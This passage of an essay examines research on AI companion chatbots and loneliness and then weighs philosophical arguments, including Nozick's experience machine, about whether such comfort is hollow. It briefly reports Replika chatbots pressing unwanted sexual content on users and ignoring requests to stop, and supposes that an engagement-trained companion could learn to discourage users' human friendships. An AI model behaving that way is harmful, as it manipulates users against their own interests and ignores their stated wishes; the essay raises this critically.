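The review by Impram and Szabo's team is not decisive either. Its 12 studies are not exhaustive, two had not been peer-reviewed, and the records of the original search were lost, so nobody can check what it left out. It shows that the evidence falls short of a strict standard, not that addiction doesn't occur. Wireheading also doesn't require addiction, since a mild habit could meet its definition without being a disorder.

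Recording reliance and harm separately may be more useful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with chat histories donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. It looked for behaviours such as repeatedly seeking comfort, struggling to end a conversation or leaving important decisions to the chatbot. It found at least one of these behaviours in 72 of 114 conversations, but visible harm in only 12. The true number may be higher, because a transcript contains only what people tell the chatbot, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

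## Are users better off after months with an AI companion?

To find out whether users are better off than they would have been without an AI companion, researchers have to follow them for months and compare them with similar people who don't have one. A chat transcript can't show this. Researchers also have to measure long-term effects separately from how users feel right after a conversation, because the two can differ.

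| Right after a conversation | Months later, compared with similar people without a companion | What this would be |
|---|---|---|
| Less lonely | No different | Hollow satisfaction |
| Less lonely or not | Worse off | Plain harm |
| Less lonely or not | Better off | Real benefit |

By this standard, satisfaction is hollow if the relief has to be renewed every day and brings no lasting improvement. Such relief may still be worth having. These studies can't settle whether feeling good is enough for well-being, because that is a philosophical question.

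### Fifteen minutes a day

A short conversation with a companion makes people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had online workers spend fifteen minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. They presented the chatbot as a human to a further group. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

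| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that people believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, but that person was a stranger who was also a paid participant, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also small. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out that videos also help.

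In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested what produces the relief by comparing three versions of the same language model: a caring companion, a formal assistant, and a limited program that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change clearly with the limited program. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Statistically, feeling heard accounted for more of the relief than the chatbot's competence did. So the relief seems to come largely from feeling understood, which is the signal that matters for wireheading.

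To see whether the relief persists over a week, the researchers had people talk to a companion for fifteen minutes a day, while a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group 314 people finished, and in the control group 362 did. Loneliness fell during the conversations on all seven days, by an average of 5.9 points.

Little of this drop in loneliness seems to have lasted until the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness fell by about 6 points during a conversation, which left them about 5 points less lonely than the control group. They must therefore have been roughly as lonely as the control group before they started talking. Loneliness declined gradually over the week among the chatbot users, but it also declined among people who only answered the questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins themselves supportive.

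This is the pattern of hollow satisfaction, but only over seven days. A week may be too short for a shy person to gain confidence from the conversations or for a heavy user to drift away from friends.

### What randomised trials find after several weeks

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting effect in either direction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the state of their relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. But the study did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so other differences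 between people may explain why some reported larger effects.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

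Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it compares ways of using a chatbot and can't show whether using a chatbot makes people better off than not using one. The same is true of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, who found that warm and cold chatbots left people with the same emotional and social health.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the OpenAI and MIT trial with an automated analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. In both, the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt that they socialised less. This is the better-known finding of the OpenAI and MIT work, but it is only a correlation. Trial participants chose how long to talk beyond what the study required, so the trial's randomisation does not strengthen the evidence that heavy use causes these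 differences.

Phang and colleagues also report that voice was associated with better well-being after they controlled for how long people used the chatbot. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues, who report no effects, but the adjustment may explain the difference. Randomisation makes the voice and text groups similar at the start, but participants decide afterwards how long to use the chatbot. If talkative people use voice for an hour but only desperate people use text for that long, a comparison of hour-long users would be between talkative people and desperate ones, and voice would look better even if it had no effect.

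These trials also mostly paid ordinary people to take part. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations on ChatGPT, and such trials will include few of these users.

According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who used the companion chatbot Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months. They also became more confident in social situations. The groups had been similarly lonely at the start, and the control group also had support, including health education events and access to counselling. By the table's standard this would be a real benefit, but it is a single result, and participants knew which group they were in when they rated themselves.

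Even where a companion helps, a person might help more. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* presents a 2026 study by Li, Folk and others that compared daily contact with a highly supportive chatbot to daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer. Texting the peer was better for loneliness. In the fifteen-minute experiment, a stranger and a chatbot had done equally well. The results may differ because a stranger can become an acquaintance over time.

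### Why heavy users would be lonelier anyway

Randomised trials rarely last longer than a few weeks, so most evidence about months of use comes from surveys of people who chose to use a companion. These surveys make it hard to tell whether companions make people lonelier or lonely people are more likely to use them. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely and 800 are not. A companion app becomes available, but it has no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely people become heavy users because they have nobody to talk to in the evenings, but only 5% of the others do.

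The app now has 100 lonely heavy users and 40 who aren't lonely, so 71% of its heavy users are lonely. Of the other 860 people, 100 are lonely, or about 12%. A survey would show that heavy users are about six times as likely to be lonely, even though the app had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

Even if the app cured 20 of the 100 lonely heavy users, 57% of heavy users would still be lonely, and the comparison would still make the app look harmful. One reason is that people sort themselves into users and non-users, which researchers call self-selection. When loneliness leads people to use the app, a survey reader can mistake it for a result of use, an error known as reverse causation.

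Self-selection can also make a companion app look better than it is. If people delete the app because it makes them miserable, a later survey of its users won't include them.

### Confiding in a chatbot

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a widely reported Stanford-led study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They surveyed each person only once, so the study can't show whether users' well-being changed over time.

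The 11.8% of participants who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The published averages suggest that the researchers kept well-being on a seven-point scale, which would make the gap about half a point. But people who used chatbots more intensively, whatever their reason, had higher well-being, by 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. The intensity scale includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots and how much they are part of daily life, so it measures enthusiasm as well as time.

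Zhang and colleagues report that companionship use is associated with lower well-being, especially when use is intensive, but their coefficients allow a milder reading. Among people with other main reasons for use, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.30 higher well-being. Among companionship users, that association was 0.31 lower, or −0.01. So intensive companionship users were no worse off than light ones, but they lacked the higher well-being associated with intensive use among everyone else.

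The result for self-disclosure, or telling the chatbot personal things, is more worrying. Among people with other main reasons for using the chatbot, disclosing more went with slightly higher well-being (0.08). Among companionship users, it went with lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). However, this difference was clear only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason, not by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

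Confiding in a chatbot might make people feel worse, perhaps because it replaces confiding in a friend, but people who already feel worse also have more to confide. In the donated histories, 61% of the most personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot probably didn't cause most of this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether people confided first or felt worse first. A single survey can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), even with the word "may".

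### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check whether a change in use comes before or after a change in loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) describes such a study of adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Over twelve months, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship.

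Emotional isolation and chatbot use each seemed to increase the other. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn calls the first result intuitive and the second "more surprising and important".

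The second result appeared when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

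Chatbot use can also come before reported isolation without causing it. Someone whose friendships fade slowly over a year might start using the app in spring and only admit to feeling isolated in summer. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events to guard against this, but friends can drift apart without any such event.

### Does it replace time with people?

An hour with a companion reduces human contact only if the user would otherwise have spent it with someone, rather than watching television, for example. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loss of contact explains lower well-being. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week.

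People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity, after the researchers took account of their earlier use and well-being. To estimate how much of this runs through human contact, the researchers multiplied two links:

- more intensive use went with less time in person (−0.17)
- more time in person went with higher well-being (0.14)

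The product is −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02, an effect that would move someone ranked in the middle of 100 people down by less than one place. The effects for companionship use and self-disclosure were about as small.

Lower in-person contact accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the association between intensity and well-being, which poorly supports the abstract's claim that it "mainly explained" the links with well-being. When the researchers added contact to the model, the remaining association was −0.06. This was no longer statistically significant, but the lack of significance doesn't show that the remaining association was zero.

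A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot use, human contact and well-being in this calculation were all measured in the second survey. The data are equally consistent with chatbots replacing time with friends, people who have lost touch with friends filling the time with chatbots, or low mood causing both the chatbot use and the reduced contact. Intensity of chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06). The researchers also simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys, and the association grew weaker as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. A lasting effect of early use should not have weakened in this way, but an effect that appears and fades quickly could have.

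Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because many had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but no correction can fully recover the missing people's answers. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Everyone in the study had used a chatbot at some point, so the study can't show how users would have fared without a companion.

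A companion could improve its user's mood while harming their friendships. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that points to this combination, so a survey that asks only about mood could miss the harm. The user's friends and family may be affected too. Zhang and colleagues note that they also lose company when the user spends evenings with a chatbot, and no measure of the user's own well-being includes this loss.

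It is plausible that AI companions displace human relationships, but this is poorly established so far. Guingrich and Graziano's randomised trial found no overall effect on relationships, but three weeks may be too short for users to lose touch with friends.

### Who appears to benefit

AI companions most clearly help people who feel lonely at the moment and want someone to listen. For them, a caring style matters more than the quality of the information. Among people who used a companion for a week, those who sent more messages got slightly more relief, though they may have written more because the conversation was going well.

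Zhang and colleagues' first survey provides evidence against the idea that long-term use of a companion helps most when it makes up for missing friends. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and they also had lower well-being. If companions filled the gap, the link between a small network and low well-being should have been weaker among companionship users, but it was about as strong for them as for everyone else. Someone with an active social life who uses Character.AI mainly for entertainment seems more likely to be content, but may well have been content before using it.

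The main evidence for a lasting benefit is the Replika result, which included greater confidence with people. This suggests that one way a companion could help for months is by letting users practise something they then do elsewhere. The loneliness experiments can't test this because they measured how people felt, not what they did afterwards.

A waiting-list trial could answer the question more directly. Researchers would recruit people who want a companion, give a random half of them access now, and make the rest wait six months. They would ask both groups about loneliness at random times of day, so that relief just after a conversation with the companion didn't dominate the answers, and measure how much time they spent with other people. Some of those waiting would probably download another app, which would make any effect look smaller than it is, so researchers would also have to record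 what the control group used.

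## If it feels good, what is missing?

Someone might enjoy talking to an AI companion for years without ever regretting it or becoming lonelier, more depressed or addicted. A critic who calls this satisfaction hollow needs a view about well-being, which is what makes a life go well for the person living it.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feeling good isn't enough also involves electrodes. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine a machine that can give them any experience they want. Electrodes stimulate their brains so that they think and feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank. They choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, they don't know that they are in a machine. Everyone else can plug in too,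 so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether they would plug in for life.

Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits them to a world made by people. Nozick then imagines other machines that fix these faults one at a time, including one that gives you any character you like and one that brings about any result you would have achieved. He still finds them disturbing, because he thinks they live our lives for us.

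His target is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The argument works best as an inference to the best explanation:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for you, because it is more pleasant.
2. Most people judge that it isn't better.
3. The best explanation is that something other than experience matters to how well a life goes.

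This isn't a proof, because people can value something that isn't valuable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine* points out. A hedonist can also look for a better explanation of why people refuse.

### Do people refuse because they value reality?

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students whether they would like to unplug if they learned that they had been in an experience machine all their lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, their answers varied with what he told them about their real lives.

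| Life outside the machine | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, most should have wanted to leave a machine they were told they were already in, at least when their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard attributes their reluctance to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

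His evidence is thin, though. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) notes that only 24 students answered each version, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. With so few answers, the true share behind the 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The Encyclopedia cites only the 13% and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the reversal look much stronger than it was. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) adds that the reversed cases have their own status quo bias, because the machine is the status quo in them.

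Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked people to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5% said the stranger should choose the machine for the rest of his life, while only 16% of another 79 people would have plugged into Nozick's original machine. Weijers later attributed 12 percentage points of the roughly 40-point difference to splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions. Some people who refused Nozick's machine had also ignored its terms, for example by worrying that it would break down.

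Rowland replies that Boris's choice can't show whether people value reality, because the machine also offers him far more pleasure. Someone could think that reality matters and still recommend the machine, just as they might recommend it over prison. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one.

The Encyclopedia raises two objections to Rowland's survey. People couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, and they could choose the real one without giving up any pleasure, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality mattered should have chosen it. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. The second is harder to answer. The survey suggests that people give reality some weight, but it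 can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

Weijers's 2018 survey suggests that some of that weight comes from people's relationships with those they love. Of 140 American adults, 42% would accept a machine in which they met only simulated people. Of another 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted, 68% would accept. A hedonist can reply that the second group was avoiding a lonely life outside, so the result doesn't separate the value of real relationships from the pleasure they bring.

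The argument is therefore weaker and no longer refutes hedonism by itself. Most people still seem to prefer reality when the pleasure is equal, though many would give it up for enough pleasure. If much of reality's appeal comes from real relationships, that matters for AI companions, which imitate them.

### One user, three theories

Suppose Martin, a 60-year-old widower, talks to an AI companion for two hours most evenings. He knows it is software, can afford it and looks forward to it. Suppose also that nothing goes wrong later. His health holds, he doesn't become lonelier, and the company never changes the product.

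According to hedonism, his evenings are good to the extent that he enjoys them. The only possible complaint is that he would have enjoyed something else more.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In the standard version, what they want has to actually happen, not just seem to them to have happened. Whether Martin is missing something then depends on what he wants. The companion can make him feel understood, but if he wants somebody to understand him, he doesn't get that, assuming that nobody is there. In another version, it is enough for people to believe they have what they want. That version would count a user who was fooled as well off, but it wouldn't give Martin the somebody he wants, because he knows what he is talking to.

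Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Lists differ, but Weijers and Munn note in *Human-AI friendship* (2022) that they often include friendship. On such a theory, Martin could be missing something good for him without wanting it or feeling its absence.

| Theory | Is anything missing from Martin's evenings? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, unless he would have enjoyed something else more |
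| Desire theory, if he wants to feel understood | No |
| Desire theory, if he wants somebody to understand him | Yes |
| Objective list that includes friendship | Yes, unless the companion is a real friend |

Nozick's own view belongs in the last row. He later wrote, in 1989, that the connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". He rejects the desire theorist's explanation that the machine is bad only because it fails to give us something we happen to want.

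### Whose desires count?

Desire theories have a problem if the companion changes what Martin wants, because his well-being may not fall even though he has lost something. Suppose he first wanted to feel understood, to have a close friend and to find a new partner. The companion made him feel understood, and five years later he no longer wants the other two. If well-being is the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, his has risen from a third to 100%, though he has gained nothing. If it is the number of satisfied desires, it has stayed at one.

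Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a want that has adjusted to what is available. The traditional example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's change of mind doesn't benefit the vine, but a companion trained for engagement may receive more reward if its user stops wanting other company, so it could learn to encourage that change. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe relationships with AI as ones in which preferences "evolve through mutual influence". In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots raised interest in AI companionship more than cold ones did, but that doesn't show that people wanted human company any less.

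A desire theorist could judge Martin's life by what he wanted before he installed the app. Like the current-reward agent's rule, this standard discounts changes he would have made on his own. People who take up music late or lose interest in promotion don't make their lives worse by doing so.

Another proposal is to ask what Martin would want if he were fully informed and had properly tried both kinds of evening. But it's unclear who could compare them well. After five years of effortless agreement, Martin may have lost his patience for friends. Someone who has never used a companion may be just as poor a judge of what it gives him.

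A third proposal is to judge the new desires by how they came about. If Martin went on some dates, disliked them and decided he preferred evenings in, that preference is his own. But his preference is suspect, even if he feels equally content, if the companion turned cold whenever he mentioned a friend and affectionate whenever he cancelled plans. This seems the best of the three answers, though parents, friends and advertisers also shape people's desires, so the difference is one of degree. It is also awkward for desire theorists, because discounting a desire for its history treats autonomy as something that matters in addition to getting what one wants, which is close to putting it on an objective list.

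### Companion users aren't in the tank

Nozick's machine is a poor model of Martin's evenings. People in the machine don't know they are in it, whereas Martin knows he is using an app. They stay for life except for brief breaks, but he can close the app and phone his sister. His job and his past are real, and he talks to the companion about them. Nozick himself says that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

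A survey by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Encyclopedia, suggests that such differences matter. When they replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change what they perceive, the share of people willing to accept rose from 29% to 53%. Like the pill, a companion leaves the user's view of the world mostly intact.

Martin's knowledge also weakens the analogy with another of Nozick's cases. In 1989, Nozick described a person who never finds out that their friends only pretend to admire their work and that their partner is unfaithful. Few of us would want this life for our children, however happy it felt. Nozick explains that such a person takes pleasure in being loved because they think they are loved. The truth would presumably destroy that pleasure, whereas Martin already knows that he is talking to software and still enjoys it.

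Knowing the truth may not fully protect someone from deception, however. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. People standing on a glass floor can be sure it will hold and still be afraid. Similarly, Martin can believe that nobody is there and still respond as if somebody were. If the comfort comes from the alief, he isn't deceived in what he believes, but he still reacts to a false appearance as if it were real.

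### What might be missing

The first thing missing from the experience machine is truth. Martin knows his companion is software, but he may be losing sight of the truth about himself. Leuenberger argues in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that other people largely shape our self-image, so someone whose jokes get laughs comes to think he is funny. If the companion laughs at every joke, Martin may form a false belief about himself, and knowing what the companion is doesn't automatically correct it. This is a good objection to flattery, but it doesn't apply to a companion that gives honest feedback.

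Philosophers who deny that AI can be a friend mostly point to its lack of reciprocity. They often start from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility and of pleasure from friendships of virtue, in which friends care about each other for their own sake. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, accepts that a chatbot can be useful and pleasant but says current ones can't care about anyone. Weijers and Munn report that Fröding and Peterson reach a similar conclusion and call the best that AI can offer an "as-if friendship".

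Weijers and Munn disagree. They argue that the feelings we associate with friendship are only a proxy for what matters, which is that both sides have good intentions towards each other and mostly find their interactions rewarding. In one of their examples, two people wish a friend equally well, and one of them is more emotional and feels much more joy at his success, but that doesn't make her the better friend. They conclude that real friendships between humans and AI are already possible.

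The example shows that stronger feelings don't make a better friend, but it can't show on its own that a friend needs no feelings, because both friends in it feel something. The other condition, good intentions towards the user, is also hard to check. If a companion is warm because its training rewarded return visits, it's doubtful that it has good intentions, or any intentions, and its kind words aren't enough to tell.

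Muldoon and Parke also point out that users can't do a companion any good, because it has no needs, and that giving to others can itself be a source of purpose. One could go further and say that it makes no sense to care about something for its own sake if nothing is good or bad for it. *Happiness in the AI age* (Verhoef and Ugar, 2026) draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, for whom happiness involves fulfilment, friendship with those close to us and just relations with strangers. In their summary for The Conversation, *People Are Marrying Holograms and Making Friends with Chatbots* (2026), Verhoef and Ugar add that AI lacks moral responsibility. A companion can produce the words of an apology, but it can't make it up to you the way a friend who forgot your birthday can.

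Achievement is missing from the tank because the person there does nothing. Martin can achieve real things with his companion's help, such as learning Italian or writing down his memories of his wife. But he hasn't won its affection by being good company, since it would be affectionate to almost anyone.

Muldoon and Parke also argue that honest feedback and conflict help people grow, and that companions tend to avoid both. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius allows in *Artificially Yours* (2026) that relationships with chatbots share some features of friendship. But she says in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that a flattering chatbot you can switch off doesn't prepare you for friendship with people. That preparation matters only to someone who will need it. If Martin has no plans to make new friends, the critic must say that growth is good for him in itself.

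The evidence on whether companions increase users' autonomy is mixed. Knox and colleagues list greater autonomy among the possible benefits, and someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a companion might gain it. But developers can change a companion's personality or add paid features without the user's consent. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Replika reviews that found roughly 800 reports of the chatbot introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Those users knew the chatbot was software and could stop using it, but they couldn't get the platonic companion they had asked for.

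### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke combine several of these complaints into a theory. They build on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used the term "cruel optimism" for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. In what they call "cruel companionship", people become attached to a product that promises intimacy but can't provide a reciprocal relationship, and the company turns their loneliness into engagement.

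Muldoon and Parke describe three mechanisms. Constant affirmation makes users more invested in the app and less able to leave. The relationship is one-sided, because only the user can be hurt and only the company can change the terms. The companion can also replace human relationships, so users stop practising the skills those relationships require. They compare the result to emotional maintenance that keeps people going while putting off any real repair.

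They accept that this doesn't happen to every user, and say they are describing a structural risk created by companies' incentives and human psychology. The theory is most persuasive about people who want close human relationships and are kept from them. To show that this happens widely, they would need evidence that companions displace other people, and that evidence is still weak. The one-sidedness doesn't depend on such evidence, because it is there from the first conversation. But concluding that it makes a contented user like Martin worse off assumes that reciprocity is good for him.

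Muldoon and Parke also blame the decline of public mental health services and community life, which leaves companies to sell individuals a remedy for a shared problem. This criticism applies even if Martin is better off with the companion than without it, because he might still be worse off than he would have been in a town with a good social club.

### Counterfeit utility

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explains what is wrong with wireheading very differently. He calls reward "counterfeit utility" when someone gets it directly, without the productive behaviour that would normally earn it. A person who does this gives society nothing in return and often harms others. He argues that this objection depends on economic scarcity. If intelligent machines could produce practically unlimited wealth, people could choose permanent bliss at no cost to others, who would then have no reason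 to disapprove.

This may explain why a society condemns wireheading, but not why people would refuse it for themselves. Nozick removed most of the economic objection by letting everybody plug in and telling readers to ignore who would service the machines. In Weijers's survey, 84% still refused, though some cited their responsibilities to other people despite the instructions.

Abundance wouldn't prevent every loss to other people, either. Even if machines did all the work, Martin's sister might miss him on the evenings he spent with his companion, and wealth can't replace a particular person's company.

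### Novels, pets and paternalism

If comfort without reciprocity is hollow, then so is much ordinary comfort. Readers grieve for fictional characters, and nobody thinks they are owed anything in return. People talk to goldfish and to photographs of the dead. The Prindle Institute cites pets and fans' one-sided ties to celebrities as relationships that can be deeply satisfying without being equal. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second life, a virtual world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. Its users also meet other real people there, so the example supports the value of virtual places better than that of virtual friends. Novels and photographs, however, comfort people without putting them in contact with anyone.

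The real alternative to an AI companion may also be television, rather than the ideal friend critics tend to compare it with. Nozick explicitly set aside cases in which the alternative to the experience machine was terrible. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt more depressed during the past week were more willing to plug in, although he tested many traits at once and calls the analysis exploratory. Telling someone that friendship would be better doesn't give them a friend, and if real life offers them little, choosing the companion may be reasonable.

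The moral objection is that calling someone else's satisfaction hollow invites paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Martin has heard the case for making friends and isn't interested. The critic claims to know better than he does what is good for him, but the critic's list of goods may just reflect the tastes of sociable people. Heath's attempt to "cure" B-19 shows the danger of such confidence, since the desires he hoped to replace were not a disorder. Munn and Weijers (2023) argue in *Can we be friends with AI?* that there is no good reason in principle to oppose friendships between humans and AI, and they conclude in the slides for their talk that we have no moral responsibility to discourage them.

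The objection is strong against banning companions or lecturing their users, but weaker against the judgement that something is missing. People can think that a friend's marriage lacks something without trying to end it. Martin might agree that his evenings lack something and still decide that they are good enough. Critics can also make demands of the company instead of the user. Asking it not to train a companion to discourage friendships leaves Martin as free as before, and arguably freer.

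Companions carry more risk than novels or pets because a companion can learn what keeps a particular user talking late into the night, and the company that runs it can benefit when he cancels dinner to keep chatting. But if that risk never leads to harm, these differences don't show that something is missing from Martin's evenings.

### Making the charge without later harm

A hedonist can't say that Martin's satisfaction is hollow, because wireheading requires that the good be absent, and for a hedonist the pleasure is the good. But a hedonist can object to a companion that people feel driven to open and don't enjoy. A user who wants the companion without liking it is already losing out, whatever happens later.

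A desire theorist can argue that contented users are missing something if they still want what the companion imitates, which researchers could find out by asking them. For example, some users may want somebody to know them but have settled for the feeling of being known. This version of the argument is the least open to the complaint about paternalism, because it rests on what the users themselves want.

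Only an objective-list theorist can claim that something is missing for a user who enjoys the companion, wants nothing else and came to that view freely. The paternalism objection is also hardest to answer in this case, because the critic has to rely on a good that the user has considered and rejected.

Nozick's later discussion suggests a position between pleasure and the list. He concludes that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". On this view, Martin's pleasure is real and counts in his favour, but some of it may not fit what he is pleased about. If he is glad that the companion missed him, he is responding to something that didn't happen. His pleasure is fitting if they spent the evening on his Italian and he finally mastered the past tense.

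## Can wireheading be done right?

An evening with his companion lifts Martin's mood for a few hours. David Pearce, a British philosopher, and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute propose changing the brain so that people would feel good nearly all the time. They agree that a button wired to the reward system would be a bad way to do it. Pearce therefore doesn't call his proposal wireheading, but Gómez-Emilsson still uses the word and argues that wireheading can be done well.

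### The treadmill and the set-point

Both proposals try to overcome the hedonic treadmill, which is the tendency of mood to drift back to its usual level after good or bad events. That usual level is the set-point, and it differs from person to person. A simple rule with invented numbers shows how the two fit together:

mood today = set-point + ½ × (mood yesterday − set-point) + effect of today's events

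Suppose someone with a set-point of 50 out of 100 gets good news worth 10 points. Their mood rises to 60, then falls to 55 the next day and 52.5 the day after. Raising their set-point to 80 would have a lasting effect. The same news would then take them to 90, followed by 85 and 82.5. Bad news worth 10 points would take them down to 70, still above the 60 that good news brought them to before.

Psychologists have published more careful versions of this rule. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016) uses one by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove, which tracks how pleasant and how energetic people feel. It uses a series of self-reports to estimate each person's set-point, how widely their moods vary, how fast they return to the set-point, and how the set-point shifts with the time of day.

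### Pearce's gradients of bliss

In 1999 Pearce published *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, which is now on his website HedWeb. He thinks two images stop people from taking lifelong happiness seriously. One is soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile and shallow, and the other is the rat that presses a lever until it dies. He wants neither, and proposes using genetic engineering to raise the set-point while leaving mood free to rise and fall around it. He regards drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps".

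Pearce calls the result information-sensitive gradients of well-being. Differences between feeling good and feeling even better would guide people as pain and pleasure do now. A mistake would feel less wonderful than a success, so people could still learn from it, but nothing would feel bad. In his 2026 posts on HedWeb, he compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. He hopes the lowest moods of the future will be better than today's highest.

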